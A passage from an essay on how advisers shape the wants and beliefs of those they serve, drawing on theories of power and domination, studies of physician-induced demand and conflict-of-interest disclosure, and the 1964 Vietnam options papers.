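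Lukes, who now treats domination as only one kind of power, takes his account of it from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. On this account, power over people is domination when it makes them less free to live according to their own nature and judgment. Spinoza listed several ways of holding people in one's power, including chains, fear, and doing them such a service that they would rather follow their benefactor's judgment than their own. Some principals come to depend on an adviser in much this last way.

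Lukes also conceded that he had written as if each person had a single set of interests, when people have many interests, which often conflict. Before she met the adviser, the minister wanted both to spare people from floods and to keep taxes low. The visits may only have strengthened one of these aims against the other. That makes it harder to say that the adviser turned her against her real interests, since both aims were already hers.

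The third edition of *Power* (2021) added two chapters that develop the theory and apply it to new cases, including technology companies' collection of personal data. Its central claim is still that power works most deeply by securing people's consent to domination. In Baldwin's reading, Lukes still required in the 2005 version that power benefit the person who holds it. Baldwin objects to this requirement, and the new definition of domination does not resolve the objection. Baldwin's counterexamples include Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union. Likewise, an adviser might persuade the minister to support a scheme that fails and destroys the adviser's own department, but the adviser would still have had power over what the minister wanted.

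### Shaping that nobody controls

Perhaps nobody decided to change what the minister wants. The ministry may have measured its success in "households protected" for thirty years, so its officials care about protecting households, and any minister who reads their papers for long enough comes to care about it too. The adviser came to care about it the same way at 22.

The French philosopher Michel Foucault thought that much of modern power works by shaping what people want. In his 1970s books on prisons and sexuality, he argued that power operates through everyday practices and expert knowledge, rather than being something that one person has and another lacks. Experts such as doctors and psychiatrists set standards of what is normal, and people learn to watch and correct themselves by those standards. Because this kind of power helps make people who they are, there may be no earlier self whose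 wants it has distorted.

Lukes objects that Foucault's earlier work leaves nobody in a position to resist or criticise, and that much of it describes how prisons were meant to work rather than what they did to prisoners. He borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Charles Taylor. People usually like the foods they ate as children, and if that counts as domination by their culture, the word "domination" is no longer useful. Harcourt (2011) thinks Lukes exaggerates his distance from Foucault, and sees important similarities between false consciousness and Foucault's idea that each society has its own "regime" for deciding what is true.

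The political scientist Clarissa Hayward developed the argument in *De-Facing Power* (2000) with evidence from two American primary schools. Teachers at the school in a poor city neighbourhood demanded strict obedience, while those at the school in a wealthy suburb encouraged children to help make the rules. Hayward argued that the city teachers were responding to dangers and job prospects they had not created, so their strictness did not show that they had more power over their pupils. The suburban children could discuss rules but had little room to question the ideas of success that everybody around them took for granted. She concluded that power is best understood as the boundaries that limit and enable what everyone can do, including teachers.

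Bahrami (2025) makes a related case about AI. He treats AI as partly autonomous, though not an agent in itself, and argues that this partial autonomy helps powerful people spread their preferred stories. His paper proposes a framework but does not test it.

Peter Morriss takes nearly the opposite view in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis*. He holds that power is an ability, which somebody must have. He agrees that social arrangements can leave people powerless, and thinks we can condemn those arrangements without finding anyone to blame, but he doesn't call this somebody's power over them. Dowding would add that if the ministry's habits happen to suit the adviser, the adviser is systematically lucky.

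Lukes takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that groups and institutions can have power and can use it without realising, but only if they could have acted differently and could have found out what they were doing. A drug company that sells a dangerous medicine without checking its effects exercises power over its customers, but cigarette companies did not exercise that kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, an adviser who never considers how two years of visits are affecting the minister can still be responsible for the result.

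For advisers, the dispute matters mainly because it affects the choice of remedy. If another adviser would not have arranged the same visits, the minister can replace this one. If anyone from the ministry would have had the same effect, she needs advice from outside it, or the ministry needs to measure something else. Hayward's account is better for finding a bias that a whole ministry shares, but less useful for judging whether a particular adviser has power.

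### Changes that people ask for

The political theorist Thomas Wartenberg called power "transformative" when it aims to leave the other person more capable. Examples are a counsellor whom a heavy drinker has asked to help him stop wanting alcohol, a doctor who tries to make a smoker care about being alive at seventy, and a music teacher who hopes that a bored pupil will come to love Bach. By Dahl's measure, all three may have a great deal of power over what other people want. Few of us would say that they dominate anyone, though Lukes notes that some therapists are manipulative.

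A change in what someone wants is therefore not enough to show domination. Something about the change or its origins has to distinguish the music teacher from a cult leader. Three signs of domination seem promising: the change serves the adviser, it works only while hidden, and the principal would reject it if they learned how it came about.

### Who gains

The most obvious warning sign is that the change in what someone wants serves the adviser. If the minister's new concern about floods leads her to double the adviser's department, we have reason to ask how she acquired that concern. The idea of supplier-induced demand rests on a similar suspicion of experts who sell the services they recommend.

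But the music teacher gains as well. A pupil who loves Bach takes lessons for ten more years, and the teacher may have hoped for that. Advisers who do their job well usually benefit from it, so an adviser's gain does not prove domination. Domination also does not require a gain. A zealot who spends years and all their savings turning a friend against her family, for the sake of her soul, ends up worse off but has still taken over the friend's judgment.

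A better version of the test is whether the adviser's efforts change with the adviser's job or with the minister's concerns. If the adviser moves to the treasury and immediately starts taking ministers to meet struggling taxpayers, the adviser was evidently choosing visits to suit their career. If the adviser had arranged both kinds of visit from the start and let the minister's questions decide where they went next, the adviser was following her concerns. This test identifies careerists but still misses zealots, who would arrange the same visits in any post.

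### What has to stay hidden

Perhaps domination works only while the principal doesn't know about it. Suppose the adviser chose the most distressing families for the minister to meet and told her that officials had picked them at random. Once she learns the truth, she may discount what she felt. Honest teaching usually still works after the pupil learns how it was done. A pupil who finds out why the teacher began with an easy piece can still enjoy it.

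Some harmless influence does depend on secrecy, however. A grandfather who lets a child win at chess is trying to make her love the game, and this would not work if she knew he was losing on purpose. Most people would consider him kind, and after a few years she will be able to beat him when he is trying to win.

Domination does not require secrecy either. The minister may know that the adviser wants the visits to change her, and they may change her anyway, because a crying child is hard to ignore whoever arranged the meeting. Lukes quotes the philosopher Susan Bordo on women who diet or have cosmetic surgery to meet a standard of beauty. Many of them understand the standard and what it does to them, and follow it because their happiness and income may depend on it.

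In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues tested a simpler kind of influence by asking people to complete forms about their end-of-life medical care with one answer already selected. Telling people about the default did not remove its effect. Defaults change choices and not necessarily wants, but the result is a reason not to rely on disclosure. An adviser who tells the minister about an attempt to influence her is being honest, but may still influence her just as much.

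### What the principal would say on finding out

The remaining mark depends on the principal's own judgment. We could tell the minister everything about how she came to care so much about floods and ask whether she accepts the change. The philosopher John Christman proposed a similar test for autonomy in 1991. Roughly, a desire is your own if you would not have resisted the way you acquired it had you paid attention to it at the time. Asking the minister avoids the charge of arrogance, since nobody else has to say what she ought to want.

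People sometimes reject good changes for poor reasons. A man who has stopped drinking may discover that his counsellor's warm remarks came from a manual, feel humiliated and start drinking again. His reaction shows that he dislikes being handled, but not that the counsellor dominated him. People may also judge a change differently in the first week than they would a year later.

A more serious problem is the principal who is content with having been influenced. Suppose the minister hears the whole story, including how the adviser chose the families, and says she is grateful. She says she was callous two years ago and somebody had to open her eyes. She may be right. But she judges the visits by how much good they did, and she now measures good largely by how many people escape flooding, a standard she acquired from the visits. A cult member who hears how the recruiters worked may be just as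 grateful. The test becomes less reliable as an adviser's influence grows, because the more completely the adviser has changed someone's values, the more likely that person is to approve of the change.

One could instead ask whether the minister would have agreed, before the first visit, to two years of visits if she had known how they would change her. This avoids the circularity, but it gives too much authority to the person she happened to be then. A twelve-year-old boy who hates classical music might refuse lessons he will later be glad of, and the callous minister might have refused to meet the families because she was callous.

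Christman saw part of the difficulty and added that the person must be able to reflect without the influence interfering. That addition may be the most useful part of the test, because one can check it without deciding whether 40 or 60 is the right thing to want. One could ask the minister to make the best case for 40, arrange for her to spend a month with people whom higher taxes would hurt, or see whether she still notices when the adviser's figures are wrong. A good teacher's pupils, by comparison, become better able to disagree with the teacher and need the teacher less each year.

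If the minister can put the case for 40 fairly, hears out the taxpayers and still wants 60, it is hard to call her dominated, even though the adviser caused her to want 60 and so had power over her in Dahl's sense. If she can no longer take the other side seriously, or will hear it only from the adviser, we can learn very little from her gratitude. In both cases the families she never met remain a problem, because she can reflect only on what she has seen, and the adviser chose where she was driven for two years.

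## Whether advisers steer clients toward their own interest

The minister's adviser may have gained a bigger department from the visits to flooded towns, but one case is not enough to show whether advisers in general steer clients toward their own interest. Medicine offers much better evidence. Patients have the formal authority to refuse treatment, but most know far less than their doctors, and in many countries doctors earn more when patients agree to more treatment. Hospitals and insurers keep records of millions of these decisions.

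### Induced demand and its limits

In *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand in the Demand for Medical Care*, Wilensky and Rossiter point out that few people in the 1980s expected a large increase in the supply of American doctors to lower prices and earnings, as people would expect in most labour markets. Evans (1974) had already suggested a reason in *Supplier-Induced Demand*. Doctors know so much more than patients that they can influence the demand for their own services without changing the price. If they do this more when they need money, a town with more doctors may have more treatment and higher fees. In some of Evans's evidence from Canada and the United States, the volume of services rose about 80% as fast as the number of doctors.

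*Physician agency* (McGuire 2000) gave the definition that later researchers have relied on. A doctor induces demand by influencing it "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". This excludes talking a frightened patient into an operation he needs, as well as sincere bad advice from a surgeon who overrates surgery. The definition avoids the dispute about what Lukes calls real interests, because it compares the advice with the doctor's own opinion of what is best for the patient. But that opinion is private, and hospital databases do not record it.

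Economists assume that inducing demand has a cost for the doctor, who may feel guilty or may lose patients as word gets around. The doctor therefore stops when the extra income is no longer worth it. In the version by Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, an obstetrician induces caesareans up to the point where

value of an extra dollar × extra fee for a caesarean = discomfort of inducing one more.

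Suppose an obstetrician delivers 100 babies a year, 15 of them by caesarean, and induces 5 of those caesareans for the extra income. A normal birth pays 1 unit and a caesarean 1.4, so the doctor earns 106 a year. Births then fall to 90, which lowers the doctor's income and makes each extra unit more valuable. If the value of an extra unit is inversely proportional to income, and the doctor's discomfort at inducing another caesarean is proportional to the number already induced, the doctor will now induce about 5.5. The induced share of births rises from 5% to 6.1%, but this recovers only about 4% of the lost income because the discomfort grows as well.

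McGuire and Pauly (1991) showed that the result depends on how strongly doctors' income is assumed to affect how much they value another dollar. Doctors maximise profit if there is no effect, but if it is very strong, they aim for a target income and try to make up every loss. In a later review, McGuire rejected the target-income theory but also found evidence that doctors do not purely maximise profit.

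Patients can get more treatment than is best for them even when they are fully informed, so overtreatment alone doesn't show that their advisers misled them. Suppose a woman with back pain wants four sessions of physiotherapy, but the clinic sells only a course of ten. Like Romer and Rosenthal's voters, she may accept too much rather than get nothing, even though nobody has misled her. Doctors may also switch to whichever treatment pays better even when their patients are well informed.

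*Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson 2014) reviews the evidence and identifies two better signs of inducement. Doctors who induce demand may treat patients more intensively after an unrelated loss of income, which a pure profit-maximiser would not do. This test misses doctors who induce the same amount of demand whatever their income. Doctors who induce demand should also treat uninformed patients differently from informed ones.

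### More surgeons, more operations

The early studies compared places. *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations* (Fuchs, 1978) divided the United States into 22 areas, using survey data on operations from 1963 and 1970. Surgeons might move to places where people already want a lot of surgery, so Fuchs first predicted the number of surgeons in each area from features such as hotel receipts, on the assumption that surgeons prefer to live in places that attract visitors. Areas with 10% more predicted surgeons had about 3% more operations per head.

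Each additional surgeon added 40 to 60 operations a year, while the average surgeon performed 150 to 200. If the newcomers were as busy as the average, they took most of their work from colleagues. Fees were higher where there were more surgeons, the opposite of what an ordinary market would produce, and the operations there tended to be less urgent. Fuchs called the results less than definitive because the study covered few areas and the price data were poor. A later study that Johnson describes used a similar method with more data and found a 1.3% increase in elective surgery.

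*Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) applied the same method to births, which doctors can hardly affect, and found that obstetricians appeared to cause them. One reason for this implausible result is that pregnant women travel to places with more obstetricians. Another is that the method failed to isolate differences in supply unrelated to demand. Fuchs had tried to allow for patients who travel, but hotel receipts may well reflect wealth or insurance as well as pleasant surroundings. Places with more surgeons do have more surgery, but after Dranove and Wehner's test, that correlation is weak evidence that the surgeons created the demand.

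### Doctors who lose income

Gruber and Owings used the falling American birth rate as a better test. Births per head dropped by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982, for reasons obstetricians did not control, such as contraception and later marriage. A caesarean paid the doctor roughly 40% more than a normal delivery and often took less time. They used records of more than 250,000 births to check whether caesareans had increased most in the states where fertility had fallen most.

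A 10% fall in fertility went with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the caesarean rate. The increase was larger for privately insured mothers, whose caesareans paid best, than for uninsured mothers, who often could not pay the bill. Such a fall in fertility would cost an obstetrician about 5% of income, since only half of that income came from childbirth. The extra caesareans brought back about 0.5% of income, or a tenth of the loss. The national fall in fertility explained only 16% of the growth in caesareans over the period, and even the growing number of obstetricians per birth explained only 32%.

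Doctors also recorded distress in mothers and babies more often where fertility fell. Births may have become riskier, or obstetricians may have chosen diagnoses that justified surgery. In the second case, an auditor would have found a good medical reason on file for each of the extra caesareans doctors had encouraged.

Heart surgeons seem to have responded much more strongly to a loss of income. The economist Winnie Yip studied 232 surgeons in New York and Washington State after Congress cut what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, paid for bypass operations. According to the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research's *Doctors sometimes compensate for Medicare fee cuts by increasing volume*, the surgeons performed more bypasses, and more expensive ones, and recouped about 70% of their lost income. They did this with both Medicare and privately insured patients,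 whereas surgeons who were only moving toward better-paid work would have done fewer Medicare bypasses. Johnson adds that the surgeons who lost the most income increased their operations the most.

The figures of 10% and 70% are hard to compare. Obstetricians may have recovered more of their lost income through gynaecology, which Gruber and Owings did not measure. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, has customarily assumed that doctors recover half of the income they lose to a fee cut by providing more services, so a practice that loses $1,000 would recover $500.

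Fee cuts do not always increase treatment, since they also make it less profitable. *Medicare physician payment reform and the utilization of cardiovascular procedures* reports that after another reform in 1992, bypass operations decreased and a cheaper heart procedure became more common. Jonathan Gruber and other colleagues found in 1999 that caesareans among patients on Medicaid, the public programme for poorer Americans, rose by 8.4% when the fee for them rose by 10%. Medicaid patients were a small part of most practices, so the change barely affected doctors' total incomes. The same pattern could have occurred with informed patients, so these results provide little evidence for or against inducement.

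This problem also affects studies of a large reform in China. Hospitals there used to sell drugs at up to 15% above the wholesale price, but from 2009 the government gradually abolished the mark-up. Fang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, compared hospitals the reform had reached with those it had not. Drug spending per admission fell by 47%, but spending on other services rose by almost as much money. The reform had little effect on how often patients had to return to hospital. *Intended and Unintended Consequences of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy* describes an even larger shift in township health centres, where inpatient care doubled and supply rather than demand seemed to be the cause.

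Ding, Liao and Qi (2025), in *Will Canceling Drug Price Markup Reduce Medical Expenses*, found that outpatient costs in several Chinese cities rose after the drug mark-up ended. Patients spent less on Western medicines, but their spending on manufactured traditional Chinese medicines rose by more than they saved. They also paid more for diagnosis and treatment. It is hard to believe that so many patients began to need different care at the same time, so doctors evidently had a great deal of influence over what patients bought. However, a hospital can also replace lost revenue by charging informed patients more or offering them larger packages of care.

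More treatment may also be good for patients. *Physician agency and patient survival* examines a change in Medicare fees that led doctors to give more chemotherapy. The median life expectancy of lung cancer patients rose by about 18%. The doctors had apparently been giving too little chemotherapy before, so their response to the fee change brought treatment closer to what was best for patients. In *A re-examination of the meaning and importance of supplier-induced demand*, Labelle, Stoddart and Rice had complained that after twenty years of work on inducement, researchers had hardly studied its effect on patients' health.

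### Patients who know more

If doctors take advantage of patients' ignorance, people with medical knowledge should get different treatment. The first comparison, in 1974, found that American doctors' families had at least as much surgery as the families of lawyers, businessmen and clergy. But a Swiss survey in 1993 found that ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their relatives to have had one of seven major operations. Both results are hard to interpret, because doctors may be healthier than other people, pay less for care or have more faith in it.

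In *Patient Knowledge and Antibiotic Abuse*, Currie, Lin and Zhang (2010) sent pairs of pretend patients to doctors in China who had a financial reason to prescribe. Both patients described symptoms, but one also asked a question that showed some knowledge of when antibiotics are appropriate. Patients who didn't ask the question got more prescriptions, a difference Johnson puts at 25%. Those who asked it were told more about side effects, although their conversations with the doctor went less well. Doctors may have taken the question as a hint that the patient did not want antibiotics, in which case the lower prescription rate would partly reflect doctors following patients' wishes.

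*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) combines differences in knowledge with differences in pay. In its model, a caesarean is appropriate when a mother's medical need reaches a certain level. An uninformed mother accepts whatever the obstetrician recommends, while an informed one accepts only appropriate treatment and thinks worse of a doctor who recommends anything else. The obstetrician does not know whether a mother is informed, and puts the probability that she is at p.

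Take a mother whose need is d points below the right level. If the obstetrician recommends surgery anyway, there is a chance of 1 − p that she agrees and the doctor earns an extra profit, π. There is a chance of p that she is informed, and then her opinion of the doctor is 2d points lower than honest advice would have made it (minus d instead of plus d). The doctor therefore recommends surgery if

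(1 − p)π ≥ 2pd, or d ≤ (1 − p)π / 2p.

Suppose surgery is the right choice when the patient's need is 50 or more, and the adviser values the profit from surgery as much as 4 points of the patient's good opinion.

| Chance that the mother is informed | Lowest need at which the doctor recommends surgery |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32 |
| 25% | 44 |
| 50% | 48 |
| 90% | 49.8 |
| 100% | 50 |

Even a modest chance of facing an informed patient prevents the worst advice. If the doctor instead loses money on surgery, the bias reverses. With a loss of 4 points and a 25% chance that the mother is informed, the doctor would wait until her need reached 56.

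Johnson and Rehavi tested this on first births in California between 1996 and 2005. They compared 3,286 mothers who were doctors with more than half a million others from educated families. In hospitals not owned by an insurer, about 29% of the other mothers had a caesarean. The rate for doctors was 2.1 percentage points lower after adjustment for age, health and other differences. Planned caesareans were equally common in both groups, so the whole gap came from decisions during labour, when guidelines are often unclear and a patient has no time to get a second opinion.

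Some Californian hospitals belonged to an insurer that paid most of its doctors a salary and bore the cost of surgery itself. At these hospitals, mothers who were not doctors had fewer caesareans than similar mothers elsewhere, while mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both kinds of hospital. Mothers who were doctors and their babies also had fewer health problems. Doctors might choose better hospitals or obstetricians, but Johnson and Rehavi estimate that this explains at most a quarter of the gap between doctors and other mothers. Obstetricians might be more afraid of a lawsuit when the patient is a doctor, which could explain one of these findings but is unlikely to explain them all.

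This is the best evidence that doctors induce demand, because treatment changes with the doctor's pay only for uninformed patients. It also suggests that the effect is limited. If mothers who are doctors get roughly the right treatment, only about one in fourteen of the other mothers' caesareans was unnecessary, though that is still a lot of surgery across a whole country.

### What the doctor changes

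McGuire describes inducement as an action to influence patients' preferences. But a mother who agrees to surgery after hearing that her baby may be in distress may have changed her beliefs without changing her preferences. The same may be true of a minister who raises the flood budget after reading a new forecast.

Johnson and Rehavi's results fit this explanation well. Medical training teaches a mother what a slow labour means, and there is no obvious reason it would make her care less about her baby's safety. If it protects her from unnecessary surgery, obstetricians probably influence other mothers mainly by shaping what those mothers believe. The lack of a second opinion during labour also adds to obstetricians' influence by limiting the mother's options.

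In other kinds of medicine, doctors may change what patients want. A cosmetic surgeon who makes a patient unhappy with a nose she had never thought about has probably done so. Her operation would look the same in the hospital's records as one chosen because of a false belief. None of these studies surveyed patients on what they cared about before and after seeing the doctor, so they can measure how much treatment changed but not how much doctors changed what patients wanted.

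### Selling houses and choosing investments

Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson used a similar comparison for estate agents in 2008. An American agent might keep about 1.5% of a sale price. If waiting another two weeks would raise the price by $10,000, the seller would gain about $9,400 after commissions and the agent only $150, so the agent has a reason to advise accepting the first decent offer. Levitt and Syverson studied nearly 100,000 sales in the Chicago area, including about 3,300 in which agents sold their own homes. The agents' homes stayed on the market 9.5 days longer and sold for 3.7% more than comparable houses.

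The 3.7% gap between the prices of agents' own homes and other sellers' homes is about $11,000 on a $300,000 house. The gap was larger where agents had a bigger information advantage, which suggests that bad advice was part of the cause. Agents may also prepare their own homes more carefully or be more patient than other sellers, so 3.7% is probably an upper estimate of the harm from the advice.

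Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to financial advisers in the Boston area. Some auditors posed as clients who had been chasing funds that had recently done well, a mistake that can earn an adviser fees, and the advisers tended to encourage them. Others posed as clients who already held a sensible mix of low-fee index funds, and the advisers often pushed them toward actively managed funds with higher fees. Because the auditors did not invest, the study doesn't show how often clients follow such advice.

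Self-interest may not be the whole explanation. Juhani Linnainmaa, Brian Melzer and Alessandro Previtero (2021) examined the personal accounts of Canadian financial advisers and found that the advisers invested much as they told their clients to. They traded often, chased returns and bought expensive funds, and they continued to do so after leaving the industry. This would not count as induced demand by McGuire's definition, because the advisers believed what they said. But a firm that sells expensive funds benefits from hiring people who believe in them, so clients may lose money to the firm's interests even when their advisers are honest.

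### Telling the client about the conflict

Crawford and Sobel's minister could correct for bias because she knew about it, and many conflict-of-interest laws rely on the same idea. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea with jars of coins. Participants saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. In one version, participants learned that their adviser gained from high guesses.

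| Adviser gains from | Does the participant know? | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16 | $14 |
| High guesses | No | $20 | $17 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24 | $18 |

Advisers gave advice about $4 higher when their conflict of interest was disclosed. Participants who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. On average, they earned less than participants who were not told, while their advisers earned more. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested that some advisers exaggerated to counter the discount they expected, and that others felt free to exaggerate once they had warned participants.

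Further experiments by the same researchers in 2011 again found that disclosing a conflict of interest could make advice worse. Participants discounted biased advice better when they could see it alongside unbiased advice. But a 2013 experiment by Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosure neither hurt nor helped, and that advisers did not think it made deception more acceptable. The harmful effect therefore seems to depend on the setting. The evidence is stronger that disclosure alone does not lead people to correct enough for a conflict.

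Disclosure also changes what advisers sell. Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar (2017) sent auditors to life insurance agents in India and found that the agents often recommended unsuitable policies that paid high commissions. When the regulator made agents disclose their commission on one type of policy, they recommended other types that also paid well but did not require disclosure. But in laboratory experiments, Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could choose whether to have a conflict of interest were more likely to avoid one if they would have to disclose it.

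Clients may follow advice even when they trust it less. In experiments that Sah, Loewenstein and Cain published in 2013, people who heard about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to take it, partly because refusing would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when they heard about the conflict from someone else, could decide in private, or had a chance to change their minds later.

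## How far governments and shareholders follow their advisers

Presidents and ministers, unlike most patients and house sellers, often choose advisers for their opinions, which makes their agreement with advisers hard to interpret. Suppose that 50 ministers favour a high flood budget, 50 favour a low one, and nobody ever changes their mind. Each looks for a like-minded adviser, and nine in ten find one. Of the 50 ministers who end up with a high-spending adviser, 45 choose a high budget. Of the 50 with a low-spending adviser, only 5 do. With those shares, 90% and 10%, Dahl's formula gives the advisers a power of 0.8, although they had no effect. If ministers had been assigned advisers at random, about half of each group would have chosen a high budget, and the formula would have correctly given a power of about zero.

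Presidents don't draw their advisers by lot. But the drafts of their papers sometimes survive, and researchers can run experiments on less senior politicians.

### The options papers of November 1964

On 1 November 1964, Viet Cong guerrillas shelled an American airbase at Bien Hoa in South Vietnam and killed four Americans. The ambassador in Saigon, Maxwell Taylor, and the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to retaliate against North Vietnam, but President Lyndon Johnson, two days away from an election, did not. Instead, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA and the Joint Chiefs, led by Assistant Secretary of State William Bundy, began to study what the United States should do next. *Military Pressures Against NVN*, part of the Pentagon Papers, gives the fullest account of their work. The Pentagon Papers were a secret Defense Department history, and its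 analysts compared the group's successive drafts.

The list of options in October had included negotiation. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that month's papers, Under Secretary of State George Ball set out four options, including working for a political settlement. Bundy wrote a paper with five, including an American offer to negotiate and a policy of quietly tolerating talks among the Vietnamese. He said it contained "all the apparent heresies" he could think of.

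In November the group worked with three options, which changed as the drafts went round.

| Option | Early November | End of November |
|---|---|---|
| A | Continue current policy, with reprisals for major attacks | The same, with some low-level pressure on the North |
| B | Heavy bombing of the North, leading at some point to talks | Faster and less flexible bombing, with talks resisted |
| C | Moderate pressure on the North to bring about talks | Stronger pressure and a tougher position in any talks |

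By the end of the month, all three options included more military pressure on the North and set conditions for talks that the analysts considered entirely unrealistic.

Withdrawal never became a separate option. Early drafts contained fallback aims in case South Vietnam collapsed, such as convincing other Asian countries that it had failed for special local reasons. Admiral Lloyd Mustin, who represented the Joint Chiefs, objected that the United States had no alternative to holding South Vietnam. The final version kept the fallback aims but no longer suggested they might have advantages.

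The Joint Chiefs also objected to the list. They pointed out that the group had implied withdrawal was possible without presenting it as a distinct option. The Chiefs put it first in their own list of five, though they opposed it. They also said that Option B, which other officials treated as the military's choice, did not match any authoritative view they knew of. Their own plan was for heavy bombing that the president could stop at any time. The Pentagon Papers analysts thought the drafters might have made B harsh partly to discourage their superiors from choosing it. If so, Option C had the same advantage as the middle camera in Simonson and Tversky's experiment. William Bundy and John McNaughton of the Defense Department both preferred C, and they had drafted the summary of the options, according to the State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December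 7*.

Johnson heard about the options on 19 November. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*, Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, described the first as a negotiated settlement on any basis the United States could get. When Johnson asked to hear the alternatives again, William Bundy described the first as continuing current policy with added reprisals. None of his three alternatives was the settlement Rusk had described.

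McGeorge Bundy, William's brother and the president's national security adviser, told Johnson that the staff were increasingly focusing on Option C and would continue unless he objected. He also said that the "devil's advocate" case for negotiation and withdrawal had not advanced. Rusk and William Bundy replied that Ball had made some progress, and someone noted that Ball had been busy with other assignments. According to the record, Johnson said he hoped nobody would make firm decisions without the military, but he did not ask to see the case for withdrawal.

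The most senior officials met several times in the last week of November. Ball doubted that bombing the North would improve matters in the South, and he disagreed with the others about how serious losing the South would be. Taylor flew in with a bleak report, and the others accepted his proposal to combine Option A with the first steps of Option C. Marks on a surviving draft suggest that officials then cut a summary of the Joint Chiefs' dissent, so that the written recommendation to the president appeared united.

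On 1 December Johnson approved a first phase, mainly current operations, some extra air missions over Laos and reprisals for major attacks. He accepted the second phase, a gradually escalating bombing campaign against the North, only in principle and on condition that government in South Vietnam improved.

### Who narrowed the choice

One reading is that the staff made the decision before it reached Johnson. The Pentagon Papers analysts wrote that his advisers had compromised on a single proposal, "precluding any real Presidential choice among viable options". The analysts thought the bombing went ahead as much for lack of other proposals as because of the arguments for it. A president can hardly order a withdrawal that nobody has planned, and a staff with different views would at least have given Johnson a worked-out plan for one.

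The staff may instead have offered Johnson what they knew he would accept. He had already committed the United States to an independent, non-communist South Vietnam in a directive of March 1964. The same analysts thought it likely that the group was getting some guidance from the White House, but couldn't tell how much it mattered. This would not be unusual, since officials develop their ideas in a political context and have to anticipate what political decision-makers will do, as Bach (2021) observes in *Bureaucracies and Policy Ideas*.

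Johnson could also refuse his advisers. On 24 December a bomb at an officers' billet in Saigon killed two Americans. Taylor, the Joint Chiefs and the commander in the Pacific all asked for the kind of reprisal the new policy allowed, and the administration decided against it. Johnson also hadn't picked all these people because they agreed with him. He had inherited most of them from President Kennedy, although he had kept them on for a year.

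A better test is what Johnson did once he had the missing option. By Ball's own account, the president first read the October memorandum in February 1965 and discussed it with him. Sustained bombing of the North began in March. In July Ball argued in person for cutting American losses, and Johnson sent more troops. This supports the second reading but does not prove it, because Johnson would have had less to undo in November, when he was newly elected. By February American aircraft had already struck the North, and allied governments had been expecting such strikes since December. The staff probably did not stop Johnson from leaving Vietnam that winter, but they spared him from having to consider withdrawal and reject it.

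### Multiple advocacy

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Alexander George (1972) proposed a remedy for advisers who settle their differences before the principal hears them. Under multiple advocacy, the president makes sure that every interesting option has an advocate, helps advocates who have fewer resources, and looks for faults in the process before they can affect the choice. George wanted the national security adviser to be the custodian of this debate, and therefore not to recommend policies, defend them in public or carry them out.

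In November 1964 Ball was the only advocate for a settlement, and he had other duties, while the Joint Chiefs could send in one formal proposal after another. McGeorge Bundy noticed the gap and told the president about it. But Bundy was also one of the advisers, and apparently favoured a firm version of Option C. A custodian with no preferred option would have had more reason to find Ball some staff and to delay the December meeting until they had finished.

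George's advocates also differ from a devil's advocate, whom everyone expects to lose the argument. James Thomson, the aide who wrote the record of the 19 November meeting, later described how the role made Ball's dissent harmless by letting Ball feel that he had done his duty and his colleagues feel that they had heard the other side.

One objection to George's plan is that a custodian who may not recommend anything will have little influence over cabinet secretaries. Robert Cutler, who worked for President Eisenhower, had such a role, unusually well defined and limited, and he seems to have had much less influence than the plan requires. The president must also want the debate. Johnson learned on 19 November that nobody had finished the case for withdrawal, and he could have asked for it. Multiple advocacy can protect a principal whose advisers have removed options without permission, but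 it won't help much if the principal prefers to have few options.

### Experiments with politicians and officials

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an adviser reversed a preference the president had already formed. *How bureaucrats shape political decisions* (Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew, 2021) retells the story from Graham Allison's history of the crisis. Kennedy wanted a precise air strike on the Soviet missiles. The Air Force told him that only a massive attack was possible, so he chose a naval blockade instead. Civilian experts later found that a precise strike would have been realistic. The head of the Air Force had what Dahl calls negative power, because the false information changed the decision but did not lead to the massive attack he favoured.

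Blom-Hansen and colleagues wanted to know whether officials can regularly influence politicians through the information they provide. For that to happen, officials must be willing to use information this way, politicians must rely on it, and the way it is presented must affect which policies politicians prefer. Researchers can't establish the first two conditions just by asking about them in a survey, because few officials will admit to manipulating politicians and few politicians will admit to depending on officials.

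They therefore ran a list experiment with officials. Some saw a list of harmless statements, and others saw the same list with a controversial one added. Everybody reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody could tell what any individual thought of the controversial one. If, hypothetically, the first group agreed with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% of the second group would have agreed with the extra statement. To measure reliance, the researchers gave politicians an online board with information from several sources and recorded which pieces they opened. They also varied how they presented the information.

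A study of five political systems found evidence for all three conditions: officials were generally willing to use information to influence decisions, politicians relied on the information officials gave them, and its presentation affected their policy preferences. The politicians were randomly assigned the version they saw, which deals with the problem of selection. But officials who express this willingness in an anonymous survey may not act on it with their own minister, who may find out.

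*The Political Power of Bureaucrats*, an earlier conference paper by Blom-Hansen, Bækgaard and Serritzlew on politicians in the United States, Italy, Belgium and Denmark, argued that officials can shape politicians' preferences as well as their agenda. "Preferences" here seems to mean politicians' views about policies rather than what they ultimately want.

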